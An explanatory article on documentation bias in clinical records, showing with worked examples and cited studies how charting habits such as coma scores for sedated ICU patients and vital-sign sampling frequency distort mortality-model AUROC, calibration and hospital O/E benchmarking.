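# Documentation bias in clinical data and how it distorts machine-learning performance comparisons between hospitals

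## What documentation bias is, and the two comparisons it distorts

Documentation bias is error in clinical data that follows the recording habits of a hospital or unit. Colleagues on a ward tend to share those habits, so their errors go in the same direction and do not average out when someone compares hospitals. This matters most for prediction models, programs that learn from past patients' records to estimate a new patient's risk of an outcome such as dying in hospital. These models take their inputs only from the electronic health record (EHR), the hospital's computer record of a patient's measurements, orders, notes and diagnoses. If two hospitals record the same illness differently, a model may well estimate different risks for it.

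### From the bedside to a row of data

Suppose doctors have sedated a 70-year-old woman with pneumonia so that a ventilator can breathe for her. Her blood has a definite oxygen level and white cell count, but nobody observes her full condition. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, treat the record as an indirect measure of that condition. Her white cell count may be high, for example, but nobody will know until a doctor orders the test. *Observed, Curated, Reused* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) adds that once the data enter research databases, a symptom that nobody looked for can become indistinguishable from one that a doctor ruled out.

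Someone has to decide to take a measurement, and that decision itself carries information. In the records of 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals, Agniel and colleagues found that patients with a normal white cell count at 4 am had a three-year survival of 85.4%, lower than patients whose count at 4 pm was abnormally low (93.0%) or abnormally high (91.4%). They attribute this to doctors generally seeing only sick patients in the middle of the night. A model trained on those records could learn that a 4 am test means danger, which would be false at a hospital where nurses drew everyone's routine bloods at 4 am.

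Financial incentives also affect what doctors record. In *Possible Sources of Bias in Primary Care Electronic Health Record Data Use*, Verheij, Curcin and colleagues (2018) contrast two payment schemes for general practitioners. The British scheme promoted blood pressure readings across the whole population, while the Dutch scheme promoted them only in patients with chronic conditions such as diabetes. Averaging blood pressure over both countries' records would therefore be meaningless, even if every reading were accurate.

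A nurse then rates the woman's consciousness on the Glasgow Coma Scale, which runs from 3 (no response at all) to 15 (fully responsive). Nobody can do this properly when a patient is heavily sedated, so the correct entry is that the score could not be obtained. *Monitoring fairness in machine learning models that predict patient mortality in the ICU* (van Schaik, Liu and colleagues, 2021) reports that staff sometimes enter 3 and sometimes 15 instead, and intensive care units (ICUs) may differ in which they prefer. Software also affects what is recorded, and Verheij and colleagues cite considerable differences between brands used in general practice.

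Someone then turns the notes into diagnosis codes. Cabitza, Ciucci and Rasoini (2018), in *A giant with feet of clay*, describe a test in which three professional coders worked on the same material with the same terminology and instructions. All three chose the same core concept 33% of the time, and in 23% of cases no two of them agreed. Whether the woman leaves hospital with a code for pneumonia alone or for sepsis as well depends partly on who codes her notes and what the hospital has taught them. The code may later serve as a predictor, a recorded item that a model uses as input. It may also serve as an outcome label, the recorded event that an analyst uses to judge whether the model's prediction was right.

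Last, an extraction program copies all this into a research database, and an analyst reduces it to a row of numbers. This step also involves choices. One widely used American database, eICU, holds heart rates in two tables, one charted by nurses and one fed by bedside monitors. Mikkelsen (2026), in *Data Stream and Hospital-Level Variation in Intensive Care Unit Vital-Sign Record Density*, found a median of 29 readings in a patient's first 24 hours in the nurses' table and 284 in the monitors'. Across the 117,572 stays in both tables, the two counts were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.024. An analyst who uses "number of heart rate readings" as a predictor therefore gets a different variable depending on the table.

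### Scoring the model and scoring the hospital

People use prediction models to compare hospitals in two ways. A developer or regulator may run a model at several hospitals and compare its performance to see whether it works. Testing it at a hospital that supplied none of the training data is called external validation. A health authority or hospital manager may instead use the model to find which hospitals have more deaths than it predicts. Documentation bias distorts both comparisons, and it can distort them in opposite directions.

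In an invented example, hospitals A and B treat the same five patients equally well. The only difference is that staff at B enter the lowest coma score for a sedated patient, which the model counts as a deep coma.

| Patient | What happened | Predicted risk of death at A | Predicted risk of death at B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Died | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | Died | 40% | 40% |
| 3 | Survived | 50% | 50% |
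| 4 | Survived (sedated) | 20% | 70% |
| 5 | Survived | 10% | 10% |

The most common measure of a model's performance is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). *Performance evaluation of predictive AI to support medical decisions* (2024) defines it as the probability that a patient who has the outcome gets a higher predicted risk than one who does not. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. With two deaths and three survivors, there are six ways to pair a patient who died with one who survived. At hospital A, the patient who died has the higher predicted risk in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. At hospital B, it is 4/6, or 0.67.

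The false positive rate is the share of patients without the outcome whom the model flags at a given threshold. If both hospitals raise an alarm at a predicted risk of 45%, the alarm goes off for one in three survivors at A and two in three at B.

Calibration is agreement between predicted risks and the rates at which the outcome occurs. If a model gives 200 patients a 10% risk of death, about 20 should die; if only 10 do, the model overestimates the risk. In the table, the average predicted risk at A is 40% and two patients in five died, so the predictions are right on average. At B the average predicted risk is 50%. A proper check compares predictions with outcomes across the whole range of risks and needs many more patients. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) cites a rule of thumb of at least 100 to 200 cases in the rarer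 outcome group. In its example of why calibration matters, doctors offer a biopsy to every man whose risk of high-grade prostate cancer is at least 10%, so a model that overestimates the risk will lead to many needless biopsies.

A model can have a high AUROC and still be badly calibrated, because AUROC depends only on how the model ranks patients. *Mortality prediction using SAPS II*, a study of 106 French ICUs, found that an established severity score had an AUROC of 0.858 but markedly underestimated how many patients would die.

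The same predictions can be used to score the hospitals. A hospital's expected deaths are the sum of the death risks that the model assigns to its patients: 0.8 + 0.4 + 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 2.0 at A, and 2.5 at B. The O/E ratio, or standardised mortality ratio, divides observed deaths by expected deaths, and a ratio above 1 counts as worse than predicted. Two patients died at each hospital, so the ratio is 1.0 at A and 0.80 at B. B looks better than A because of the same wrong entry that made the model look worse at B. If B had instead habitually entered 15 for patients in a coma, its expected deaths would have fallen and its ratio would have risen.

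In *Treatment Limitation and Risk-Adjusted Mortality Benchmarking in 190 Intensive Care Units*, Nyambod, Wagoh and colleagues (2026) applied APACHE IVa, a standard American model of death risk in intensive care, to 136,236 stays. The model predicted that 11.8% of patients would die and 8.9% did, a ratio of observed to predicted deaths of 0.75. Van Calster and colleagues discuss a ratio of 0.65 for a model of death from Covid-19, tested on 24 groups of patients, and take it to mean that the model tends to overestimate risk. In hospital benchmarking, a unit with the same ratio would get credit for good care. The ratio alone can't show which interpretation is right. Crediting the hospital makes sense only if the model is equally accurate everywhere, and differences in recording undermine that assumption. Shine (2012), in *Risk-Adjusted Mortality*, argues that documentation and the severity of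 patients' illness both affect the ratio more strongly than quality of care does.

### Why scattered errors and shared habits behave differently

Random charting errors usually have little effect on a hospital's total because they largely cancel out. Suppose a unit has 1,000 admissions, with 100 expected deaths and 100 actual ones, so its ratio of actual to expected deaths is 1. If charting errors shift the predicted risk of 300 sedated patients by 10 percentage points each, up or down at random, the typical error in expected deaths is 0.10 × √300, or about 1.7, which usually keeps the ratio between about 0.98 and 1.02. But if a charting convention raises the predicted risk of all 300 by 10 points, expected deaths rise by 30 and the ratio falls to 0.77.

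Large volumes of data do not reduce systematic errors, as Verheij and colleagues point out. In a unit ten times as large, random errors would come to only about 5.5 deaths in 1,000, but the convention would still inflate expected deaths by 30%.

Cancelling in the total is not the same as being harmless, though. Luijken, Groenwold and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings*, write the recorded value W as

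W = ψ + θX + ε

where X is the careful measurement, ψ a constant shift, θ a stretching or shrinking of the scale, and ε random scatter. They then simulated what happens when a model moves to a place where these terms differ. With one predictor and a constant shift at the new site, the AUROC stayed at 0.70 but the predicted risks were too high across the board. With more scatter at the new site, the AUROC fell from 0.745 to 0.655 while the average predicted risk remained correct. So an evaluator who looks only at AUROC can miss a shift entirely, and one who looks only at totals can miss the scatter. The sedation habit in the table is neither of these pure cases. It changes the risk of some patients and leaves the others alone, which reorders them, and so it damages the AUROC and the total together.

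The simulations also showed that the model's calibration held up when both sites recorded the predictor with the same amount of error, but failed when the sites differed, even if the new site was the more careful one. Moving a model to a site with less random error raised the AUROC from 0.655 to 0.745 but left the predicted risks too close to the average. The damage to a comparison therefore comes from the difference in recording practice, meaning the habits and rules a hospital or unit follows when entering data.

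### How wide the term should be

Van Schaik and colleagues, who worked at Microsoft and Philips on a model for benchmarking ICUs, define documentation bias as measurement error in the clinical features used to train a model. This definition suits their test case, the coma scores of sedated patients, but it is too narrow for comparisons between hospitals in general. It covers wrong values but not how often or at what time staff take measurements, and the Boston results suggest that a model can rely heavily on both. It also leaves out outcomes, which hospitals record in different ways. Van Calster and colleagues cite a review of 27 delirium studies whose assessment methods differed so much that the reported incidence varied widely. A correct prediction of delirium can be counted as wrong because nobody checked the patient. The definition at the head of this section therefore includes frequency,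 timing and outcome labels. Unlike theirs, it excludes random errors.

The record of a 4 am blood test is accurate, so it is fair to object to calling all of this error. Agniel and colleagues argue that such traces of how care works carry a signal that can improve predictions, and are not noise or a data-quality problem. They are right about prediction within one hospital system, but errors arise when a model trained in Boston is used at a hospital where a 4 am test means something else.

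Three other things can produce the same numbers, and each calls for a different remedy. One is a faulty device. *Bias in Machine Learning* (2020) repeats epidemiologists' distinction between instrument error, such as bad calibration, and observer bias, which comes from the observer. In a database, a glucose meter that gives high readings may look identical to ward staff who habitually round up. A technician can recalibrate the meter, but even a new meter wouldn't stop staff from rounding.

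Another cause is deliberate misreporting. Where payment depends on diagnoses, hospitals have a reason to record more serious ones, a practice known as upcoding. Yet Cabitza and colleagues caution against attributing distorted data to negligence or fraud alone, and honest efforts to improve documentation can change the figures just as much. Antonios (2016), in *Impact of documentation on interpretation of administrative data*, cites programmes that trained hospital staff to document complications more fully. Expected mortality rose while observed mortality did not change, so the ratio of observed to expected mortality fell.

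Case mix, the actual make-up of a hospital's patients by age, illness and severity, is the hardest factor to separate from documentation bias, because sicker patients generate more records. *Hidden in plain sight* (Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues, 2014) found that surgical patients in a severe category of ill health had about five times as many days with laboratory results as healthy ones. A long record may therefore reflect thorough documentation or severe illness. Nyambod and colleagues had the same problem with orders that limit treatment, such as do-not-resuscitate orders, which APACHE IVa leaves out. When they added these orders to the model, 38 of 162 units moved to a different quarter of the ranking. The units that recorded such orders most often did so 3.58 times as often as those that recorded them least, and balancing the two groups on 12 patient characteristics reduced this only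 to 2.89. The remaining difference may partly reflect unmeasured illness, partly how doctors approach the end of life and partly, as the researchers acknowledge, what the units write down.

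## How intensive care units record coma scores for sedated patients

The Glasgow Coma Scale rates how a patient responds. A nurse or doctor gives 1 to 4 points for opening the eyes, 1 to 5 for speech and 1 to 6 for movement, and adds them up. The total ranges from 3, for a patient who does nothing even in response to pain, to 15, for a patient who opens her eyes unprompted, knows where she is and obeys commands. Low scores are a strong warning sign in intensive care, so many models use the scale to predict a patient's risk of death.

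Sedation suppresses the responses that the scale measures. The woman with pneumonia might have scored 13 before her doctors sedated her, because she was confused and opened her eyes only when someone spoke to her. An hour later she does not open her eyes, speak or move, and a nurse who applied the scale literally would give her 3, mostly because of the drug. A breathing tube also lowers the score, but by less. A fully awake patient on a ventilator cannot speak, so she gets 1 point for speech and a total of 11, unless her unit has a rule for such cases.

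### What staff enter

Van Schaik and colleagues attribute the differences between units to a lack of clear guidance. They add that a unit may change its practice without announcing or recording the change. There are reasonable arguments for each of the competing entries.

A nurse who enters 3, the lowest coma score, for a sedated patient is recording what she sees. A 2005 inquiry by NCEPOD, a British body that reviews hospital care, had coma scores for 1,431 intensive care patients. So many of the scores were very low that NCEPOD thought staff had probably entered 3 for sedated patients when they should have given the score from before sedation. The questionnaire asked for the first score on admission but did not specify a time, so some scores may have been taken 24 hours after arrival.

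Recording a coma score of 15 for a sedated patient assumes that the patient's brain is normal. This was the earlier practice in APACHE (Acute Physiology and Chronic Health Evaluation), the family of American severity scores that includes APACHE IVa. Units differ in how readily they sedate patients, and if sedation lowered the coma score, a unit could raise its patients' predicted risk by sedating more of them. Recording 15 prevents this, but it also scores a patient who was already comatose before sedation as fully alert.

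Staff can also enter the last score from before sedation. *Case mix, outcomes and comparison of risk prediction models*, a study of head injuries, reports that units in the Case Mix Programme, a British audit of critical care, do this for anyone sedated at any time in the first 24 hours. This score is probably the closest to what doctors want to know. But it is available only if somebody scored the patient before sedation, which may not happen when an ambulance crew sedates the patient at the roadside. It also goes out of date if the patient's brain gets worse under sedation.

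The fourth version of APACHE, from 2006, added the option "unable to score due to medications". The entry is accurate, but a model still needs a number, so the people who built the model choose the score instead of the nurse.

Some units estimate sedated patients' coma scores. In *SOFA in sepsis*, a study at Peking Union Medical College Hospital, nurses made a best guess based on clinical experience.

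### From the entry to a predicted risk

An APACHE model gives points for abnormal vital signs and blood tests, for age and for chronic illness, and converts the total into a probability of death. The second version, from 1985, is simple enough to work through by hand. MSD Manuals' *APACHE II Scoring System by Diagnosis* gives the equation as

ln(odds of death) = −3.517 + 0.146 × S + adjustments for emergency surgery and diagnosis

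where S is the total score. The coma scale contributes 15 minus the patient's coma score, so an entry of 15 adds nothing and an entry of 3 adds 12 points. Each point multiplies the odds of death by about 1.16, and 12 points multiply them by 5.8.

Take an invented patient who has 10 points from everything else and needs no adjustment for surgery or diagnosis. Her predicted risk depends on what the nurse enters:

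| What the nurse enters | Coma score | Points added | Predicted risk of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed normal | 15 | 0 | 11% |
| Score before sedation | 13 | 2 | 15% |
| Best guess | 10 | 5 | 21% |
| Response under sedation | 3 | 12 | 42% |

The patient is identical in every row. The Merck Manuals' *Acute Physiologic Assessment and Chronic Health Evaluation (APACHE) II Scoring System* gives 71 as the highest possible APACHE II score, so the coma scale can account for up to 17% of the maximum.

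The scale has slightly more weight in APACHE IV, which uses 142 variables. Simkins, Iqbal and colleagues (2019) note in *Inter-Rater Reliability and Impact of Disagreements* that a coma score of 3 adds 48 of a maximum 252 points (19%). They say no other element can change the predicted risk as much.

When a patient's coma score is entered as "unable to score," APACHE IV assigns no coma points, just as it would for a score of 15, but a separate term in the equation raises her predicted risk. Simkins and colleagues measured this increase by putting several patients through the published equations and changing only the coma entry. "Unable to score" had about the same effect as a score of 9 or 10, and it raised an individual's predicted mortality by as much as 20% compared with a score of 15. Some of the staff who extracted the data had believed that "unable to score" and 15 were roughly equivalent.

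Philips, which sells software for monitoring ICUs remotely, found a similar figure in its own data. Patients recorded as "unable to score" had about the same risk as patients with a score of 8. Because its model needed a numeric score, the software now converts the entry to 8. Simkins and colleagues take the agreement between 8 and 9–10 as support for both figures. However, both describe an average sedated patient. Using either figure will make the predicted risk too high for a unit that mostly sedates people for a few hours after routine surgery, and too low for a unit that mostly sedates people with brain injuries.

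### What one habit does to a hospital's ratio

In another invented example, a hospital has 1,000 intensive care stays in a year, 300 of them with sedation. Of the 80 patients who die, 42 are unsedated and 38 are sedated. The model gives each of the 700 unsedated patients a 6% risk of death. It gives each sedated patient an 8% risk if staff enter a coma score of 15 and a 25% risk if they enter 3.

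| | Staff enter 15 | Staff enter 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths, unsedated | 42 | 42 |
| Expected deaths, sedated | 24 | 75 |
| Expected deaths, total | 66 | 117 |
| Observed deaths | 80 | 80 |
| O/E ratio | 1.21 | 0.68 |
| Survivors flagged at a 20% threshold | 0 of 920 | 262 of 920 |
| Deaths flagged at a 20% threshold | 0 of 80 | 38 of 80 |

Recording sedated patients' coma scores as 15 makes the hospital appear to have 21% more deaths than expected, while recording them as 3 makes it appear to have 32% fewer. Recording them as 3 also makes the model look worse, because its false positive rate rises from 0 to 28%.

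Neither entry is right here. Of the sedated patients, 12.7% died, which lies between the two predictions, as one would expect of people who are sicker than those who need no sedation but mostly not in a coma. A hospital could also reach a ratio of 1 by accident, despite inconsistent charting. Each patient whose entry changes from 15 to 3 adds 0.17 expected deaths, so the ratio would be almost exactly 1 if staff entered 3 for 82 of the 300 patients and 15 for the rest.

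The AUROC does not reveal the problem either. In this example it is 0.60 with either entry, because the sedated patients rank above the unsedated ones whether their predicted risk is 8% or 25%. Real patients differ in many other ways, so entering 3 will rank some sedated patients above unsedated ones who are in more danger, as in the five-patient table earlier. But if everyone in a unit follows the same convention and sedated patients tend to be seriously ill, the ranking may be only slightly worse even though the predicted risks are far off.

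### How much the choice matters in practice

In a sample of 40 American hospitals, the share of intensive care patients whom staff could not score because of sedation or paralysis varied widely between units. The choice of what to record for these patients therefore affects some units more than others.

Because that share varies between units, a change of rule would shift expected deaths more in some units than in others. This would help some units in a league table and harm others, even if every unit followed the rule in the same way.

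Simkins and colleagues studied how consistently people apply the same rule to the same patients at a teaching hospital in St. Louis that had just started to use APACHE IV for benchmarking. Nine clinicians, eight of them nurses, had trained in the method for three months. Two of them independently extracted the data from each of 41 charts, one around the time of admission and the other later from the record. Both could use only information from the patient's first day.

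The two readers of each chart gave the same coma score for 26 of the 41 patients. Seven of the 15 disagreements were by a single point. Of the eight larger ones, five arose because one reader chose "unable to score" and the other did not. The ratio of observed to expected deaths was 1.009 with the first readers' coma scores and 1.134 with the second readers', a statistically significant difference. Observed deaths were the same in both calculations, so the first readers' scores produced about 12% more expected deaths. The five disagreements over "unable to score" accounted for half of the gap.

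The readers chose different diagnosis categories for 13 patients, nearly as many as they disagreed about on the coma scale, yet the ratio barely changed (1.009 against 1.007). Some of these diagnosis disagreements changed a patient's predicted mortality by more than 10%, but they went in both directions and cancelled out, unlike the coma score disagreements.

This is thin evidence for a difference of any particular size, but better evidence that a few entries can move a ratio. The study used only 41 charts from one hospital, and many of the patients were on ventilators, so the "unable to score" option came up more often than it would elsewhere. When Simkins and colleagues let all the manually entered items differ at once, the ratios were 0.995 and 1.132. The gap was almost the same, but it was no longer statistically significant. Earlier studies of older APACHE versions had also found no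 significant effect from all the items together, and one concluded that the errors were random enough to offset each other. Simkins and colleagues reject that conclusion and say the new option increased the effect of disagreements. The readers also changed from chart to chart, so the gap between them does not reflect a hospital's consistent practice.

Afterwards the St. Louis team wrote a decision rule. Staff choose "unable to score" for patients on sedating or paralysing drugs if nobody assessed them in the 12 hours before the drugs were given, or if their condition or a procedure has probably changed their consciousness since. Patients who have just had surgery are scored 15 unless there is reason to suspect otherwise. Staff said the rule made the choice clearer, but the team had not yet measured whether staff agreed more often.

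Other data suggest that patients with very low scores include both those with severe brain damage and those under heavy sedation. Dong and Cremer (2011), in *Limitations of the use of the Glasgow Coma Scale*, followed 1,128 patients in a Dutch ICU. Among those whose best movement score on the first day was 1 (no movement), 62% died. Among those who scored 2 or 3 (abnormal reflex movements in response to pain), 79% died. If the scale reflected only brain damage, the lowest score should have had the highest death rate. Some of the patients who did not move were probably heavily sedated, though chance could also have contributed to the difference. APACHE IV predicted deaths less well in patients whose main illness was not neurological (an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.79, against 0.85 to 0.86 for patients with acute brain injury). Its predictions improved when the researchers filled in missing parts of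 the coma score from other observations. They suggest abnormal pupils, a sedation scale and the use of sedatives as substitutes.

### Comparing units that often enter 3 with units that rarely do

Van Schaik and colleagues tested the effect across many hospitals. They split ICUs into three groups by how often staff entered a coma score of 3: the top 5%, the bottom 5%, and the 90% in between. They then compared an older model with a new one designed to be less sensitive to charting habits, using the same data and predictors for both. Each model flagged patients whose predicted risk of death reached 5%. The true positive rate in the table is the share of deceased patients whom the model had flagged.

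| How often the unit enters 3 | AUROC, old | AUROC, new | True positive rate, old | True positive rate, new | False positive rate, old | False positive rate, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most often (top 5%) | 0.890 | 0.930 | 0.915 | 0.890 | 0.356 | 0.178 |
| In between | 0.882 | 0.923 | 0.864 | 0.855 | 0.277 | 0.167 |
| Least often (bottom 5%) | 0.852 | 0.911 | 0.687 | 0.723 | 0.154 | 0.098 |

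With the old model, more than a third of the survivors in the top group triggered a flag. Van Schaik and colleagues attribute this to sedation. They say the patients were not in a coma, but staff had entered a coma score of 3 because they could not assess them. The rate halved with the new model, and the researchers conclude that it is more robust to documentation bias.

The pattern fits that explanation, but the halving of false positives in the top group overstates the support for it. False positives also fell by 40% in the middle group and by 36% in the units that rarely enter 3. A 40% fall would have taken the top group's rate from 0.356 to about 0.214, and it actually fell to 0.178. So about four-fifths of the top group's improvement matches what the new model achieved in the middle group, and only the remaining fifth is specific to the units with the habit.

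A newer model can do better everywhere for ordinary reasons. A model that overestimates risk will put too many survivors above a fixed 5% threshold in any unit, and a better-calibrated model will flag fewer of them. The older model that van Schaik and colleagues used may have had this fault, as APACHE IVa did in the study by Nyambod and colleagues. Better calibration can't be the whole explanation, because lower predicted risks alone would also have made the model miss more deaths, and the true positive rate in the middle group hardly changed. The AUROC also rose in all three groups, so the new model ranks patients better too.

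Van Schaik and colleagues summarise the gap between groups with the equalized odds ratio. This metric divides the lowest false positive rate among the groups by the highest, does the same for the true positive rates, and takes the smaller result. (They describe it as the highest ratio, but their figures match the smaller one.) A value of 1 means that the model makes both kinds of error equally often in every group. The ratio rose from 0.43 under the old model to 0.55 under the new one. Survivors in the top group were 2.3 times as likely to be flagged as survivors in the bottom group under the old model, and 1.8 times as likely under the new one. The relative gap narrowed, but most of it remained.

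The AUROC figures fit less well with the idea that false entries of 3 were impairing the old model's predictions. Its AUROC was highest in the group with the most false positives and lowest in the group with the fewest. If the false entries had badly disrupted the model's ranking of patients by risk, the group with the most false positives should have had the lowest AUROC. The false entries may have shifted predicted risks without changing the ranking much, as in the invented hospital, or many of the entries may have been true.

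Units that often enter 3 may have more patients in a coma. In the same paper, the new model flagged 86% of patients who arrived after a cardiac arrest (AUROC 0.82 in that group) but only 1% of those with diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous but treatable complication of diabetes (AUROC 0.96). A unit that takes in many cardiac arrest patients will have many genuine 3s and many flagged survivors, even if its charting is perfect. Van Schaik and colleagues did not compare the groups' diagnoses or separate sedated patients from the others, so their comparison cannot distinguish charting habits from differences in case mix.

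The paper also gives no confidence intervals and no number of patients or units behind each figure, and the top and bottom groups each contain only 5% of the ICUs. The researchers propose showing sample sizes in future versions.

They focus on false alarms in the top group, but the bottom group may have the more serious problem. The old model failed to flag 31% of the patients who died in the bottom group, compared with 8% in the top group. The new model still missed 28% in the bottom group. If staff in those units enter 15 for sedated patients, the model will underestimate the danger to some of them. Another possible explanation is that these units have mostly low-risk patients, whose deaths are harder to predict. The data are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

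### A model built to withstand changes in charting

The new model in that comparison, the Philips Critical Care Outcome Prediction Model, came from a larger project that Liu, Armaignac and colleagues (2023) reported in full in *Improving ICU Risk Predictive Models Through Automation*. It is a generalised additive model, which fits a separate curve for each predictor and adds the results. Unlike in APACHE II, the risk attached to a coma score therefore doesn't have to change by the same amount at every step. Liu and colleagues also reworked the three kinds of input they thought most likely to be affected by charting habits: admission diagnoses, coma scores and extreme vital signs.

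The data came from ICUs in Philips's remote monitoring programme and covered 509,586 stays that ended in 2017 or 2018. The researchers randomly assigned three-fifths of the stays to building the model and two-fifths to testing it. For deaths in the ICU, the new model had an AUROC of 0.925 and APACHE had 0.88. For deaths anywhere in the hospital, the figures were 0.90 and 0.86. The new model was also better calibrated across diagnoses, ICU types and individual units in individual years.

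The model is accurate by those figures, but they give little information about documentation bias. The researchers split the stays at random, so patients from the same ICU could be in both the training and test sets. The test data therefore contained charting habits that were also in the training data, and the test was not an external validation. The comparison also favours the model over APACHE because the researchers fitted the model to recent patients from the same programme, while APACHE's developers used older data from elsewhere.

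Liu and colleagues also studied two health systems that had abruptly changed how they charted coma scores. They compared predictions from the year before each change with predictions from the year after, covering more than 120,000 patients. The new model's predictions were more stable than those of APACHE IVa.

This design is much stronger than grouping units by how often they enter a score of 3. A hospital's patient mix rarely changes suddenly, so if predicted risks jump in the month when the charting changes, the charting is the obvious cause. The design also mostly removes the case-mix differences that complicate the comparison by van Schaik and colleagues. However, the evidence comes from only two health systems, and a hospital that changes its forms may change its sedation practice at the same time.

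Stability should be measured alongside accuracy, because a model that ignored the coma score would be perfectly stable when charting changed but would lose one of its best predictors. The high AUROC suggests that Liu and colleagues avoided this loss of accuracy, at least on average. Omar Badawi, one of the researchers, argues in the Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Machine Learning Helps Develop Better ICU Benchmarking Model* (2025) that benchmarking should rely more on physiology even if the model becomes somewhat less accurate. He also wants routine monitoring for changes in the incoming data, and recalibration at individual sites where needed. That advice fits the results of van Schaik and colleagues, who found smaller but persistent gaps between groups even with the new model.

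Philips has a commercial interest in the result, because it runs the monitoring programme that supplied the data and the model bears its name. Liu, Badawi and their colleague Atallah were all Philips employees in the 2021 paper. By 2023, Liu and colleagues listed a wider range of employers, including Philips, Johnson & Johnson and several American health systems. The team concluded that its evidence supported capturing coma scores for benchmarking automatically instead of using trained staff. That conclusion suits a company that sells the automation, but it is not unreasonable, given how often the trained readers in St. Louis disagreed. However, automation replaces only the person who copies the score from the chart. A nurse still decides between 3, 15 and "unable to score", and the software uses that choice. The 2021 and 2023 papers concern the same model and have overlapping authors, so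 they are not two independent confirmations. A test by a team without ties to Philips, in hospitals outside its programme, would add more than another analysis of the same database.

### Newer scoring rules

One response is to replace the Glasgow scale with the FOUR score (Full Outline of UnResponsiveness), which rates eye and limb responses, brainstem reflexes and breathing, so it doesn't require speech and suits patients with a breathing tube. *The Predictive Validity of the Full Outline of UnResponsiveness Score*, a review, concludes that the score may predict death better than the Glasgow scale in ICU patients with low consciousness, and suggests adding it to mortality models. But few of the reviewed studies included sedated patients, and many covered only neurological illness. It is less clear that the score solves the problem of sedation, since sedatives also suppress eye and limb responses.

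Another response is to write a clearer rule for the existing scale. The Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA), which gives 0 to 4 points for the failure of each of six organ systems, had not changed since 1996. Ranzani, Singer and colleagues (2025) revised it in *Development and Validation of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA)-2 Score*, using expert panels and data on 3.34 million admissions to 1,319 ICUs in nine countries. They did so partly because ambiguities in the old version had led to inconsistent scoring. Under the new rule, staff use the last coma score from before sedation. If that score is unknown, the patient gets 0 points for the brain, the same as someone who is fully alert.

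SOFA-2 predicted deaths in the ICU slightly better than the original SOFA, with an AUROC of 0.79 against 0.77. This comparison does not test the sedation rule, because the patients' data date from 2014 to 2023, before the rule existed, and their coma scores reflect whatever conventions the hospitals followed at the time. Ranzani and colleagues describe SOFA-2 as a measure of organ failure and did not intend it to compete with APACHE in predicting death, but researchers may still use its points as a predictor in models that compare hospitals.

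The rule should end the choice between 3 and 15 wherever staff follow it, but it also makes the score depend on what somebody wrote down earlier. Suppose two hospitals each admit a patient who had a coma score of 7 before an emergency doctor sedated him, but only one patient's score was charted. That patient gets 3 points for the brain, and the other gets 0. Ranzani and colleagues found that each additional SOFA-2 point was associated with 1.378 times the odds of dying in the ICU, so three points correspond to odds about 2.6 times as high. The hospital with the poorer notes will appear to have the healthier patient, and if he dies, his death will count more heavily against it.

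## How often measurements are taken and charted

Hospitals can produce different records of the same patient even when every entry is accurate. One unit charts a heart rate every hour, while another stores a reading from the bedside monitor every few minutes. Many prediction models use the most extreme value of the day, and more readings make an extreme value more likely. Staff also measure more often when they are worried, so a model can learn to predict from how often measurements are taken.

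### Why more readings make a patient look sicker

Severity scores such as APACHE II and SAPS II give points for the worst value of each vital sign and blood test over 24 hours. *Simplified Acute Physiology Score (SAPS II) and expanded version* lists no points for a heart rate of 70 to 119 beats a minute and 4 points for 120 to 159. Suppose a patient's heart rate stays near 90 all day but reaches 121 once. She gets the 4 points only if her heart rate is measured and charted at that moment.

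In a simplified case, a patient's readings are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of 90 and a standard deviation of 10. The expected highest of n readings is then 90 + 10 × e(n), where e(n) is the average maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. The value of e(n) is 1.03 for 4 draws, 1.95 for 24 and 2.86 for 288. Each reading has a 0.135% chance of reaching 120, so the chance that at least one of n readings does is 1 − 0.99865ⁿ.

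| Readings in 24 hours | Expected highest reading | Chance that at least one reaches 120 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (every six hours) | 100 | 0.5% |
| 24 (hourly) | 109 | 3% |
| 288 (every five minutes) | 119 | 32% |

The lowest reading moves away from 90 by the same amount in the other direction.

Real readings are correlated, which shrinks the gap. A patient with a heart rate of 95 at noon will probably have one close to 95 at five past. Suppose three-quarters of the variance comes from a level that stays the same all day and a quarter from changes between readings. The changing part then has a standard deviation of 5 instead of 10, and the expected highest reading is 95 with 4 readings and 100 with 24, a gap of about 5 beats per minute instead of 9. Readings five minutes apart are even more alike, so going from 24 to 288 readings adds less than the table shows.

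### Charting by hand and by machine

Two small studies compared manual and computerized charting on the same patients. *The use of intensive care information systems alters outcome prediction* (1998) covers 50 patients at a Dutch teaching hospital whose measurements were charted both by hand and by computer. The computer record had more abnormal values for every variable except temperature. Mortality predicted from it was 15% higher with APACHE II and 25% higher with SAPS II. If observed deaths stay the same, a 25% rise in expected deaths lowers a hospital's O/E ratio from 1.0 to 0.8.

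With SAPS II, only 23 of the 50 patients had higher scores from the computer record, and their predicted mortality rose by an average of 64%. The problem also affected a model the Dutch team tried that uses only data from around the time of admission. Only 13 patients had higher scores with this model, but their predicted mortality rose by an average of 148%, and predicted mortality for the whole group rose by 24%.

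*Sampling rate causes bias in APACHE II and SAPS II scores* (Suistomaa, Kari and Ruokonen, 2000) covers 69 consecutive emergency admissions to a university hospital's intensive care unit. When the researchers replaced the nurses' hourly entries with two-minute readings from the monitors, APACHE II scores rose by 7.8% and SAPS II scores by 11.5%. They also drew blood every two hours, whether or not a doctor had asked for it. With both changes, the scores were about 14% higher than with ordinary charting.

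| | Ordinary charting | Frequent readings and blood tests |
|---|---|---|
| Average predicted risk of death, APACHE II | 21% | 25% |
| Average predicted risk of death, SAPS II | 23% | 31% |
| O/E ratio, APACHE II | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| O/E ratio, SAPS II | 0.53 | 0.41 |

The same eight patients died in every calculation, so the unit's ratio improved by 17% or 23% without any change in care. Eight deaths are far too few to judge the unit or to tell which set of scores ranked the patients better, but the small number does not affect the comparison between the columns, which depends only on the predicted risks.

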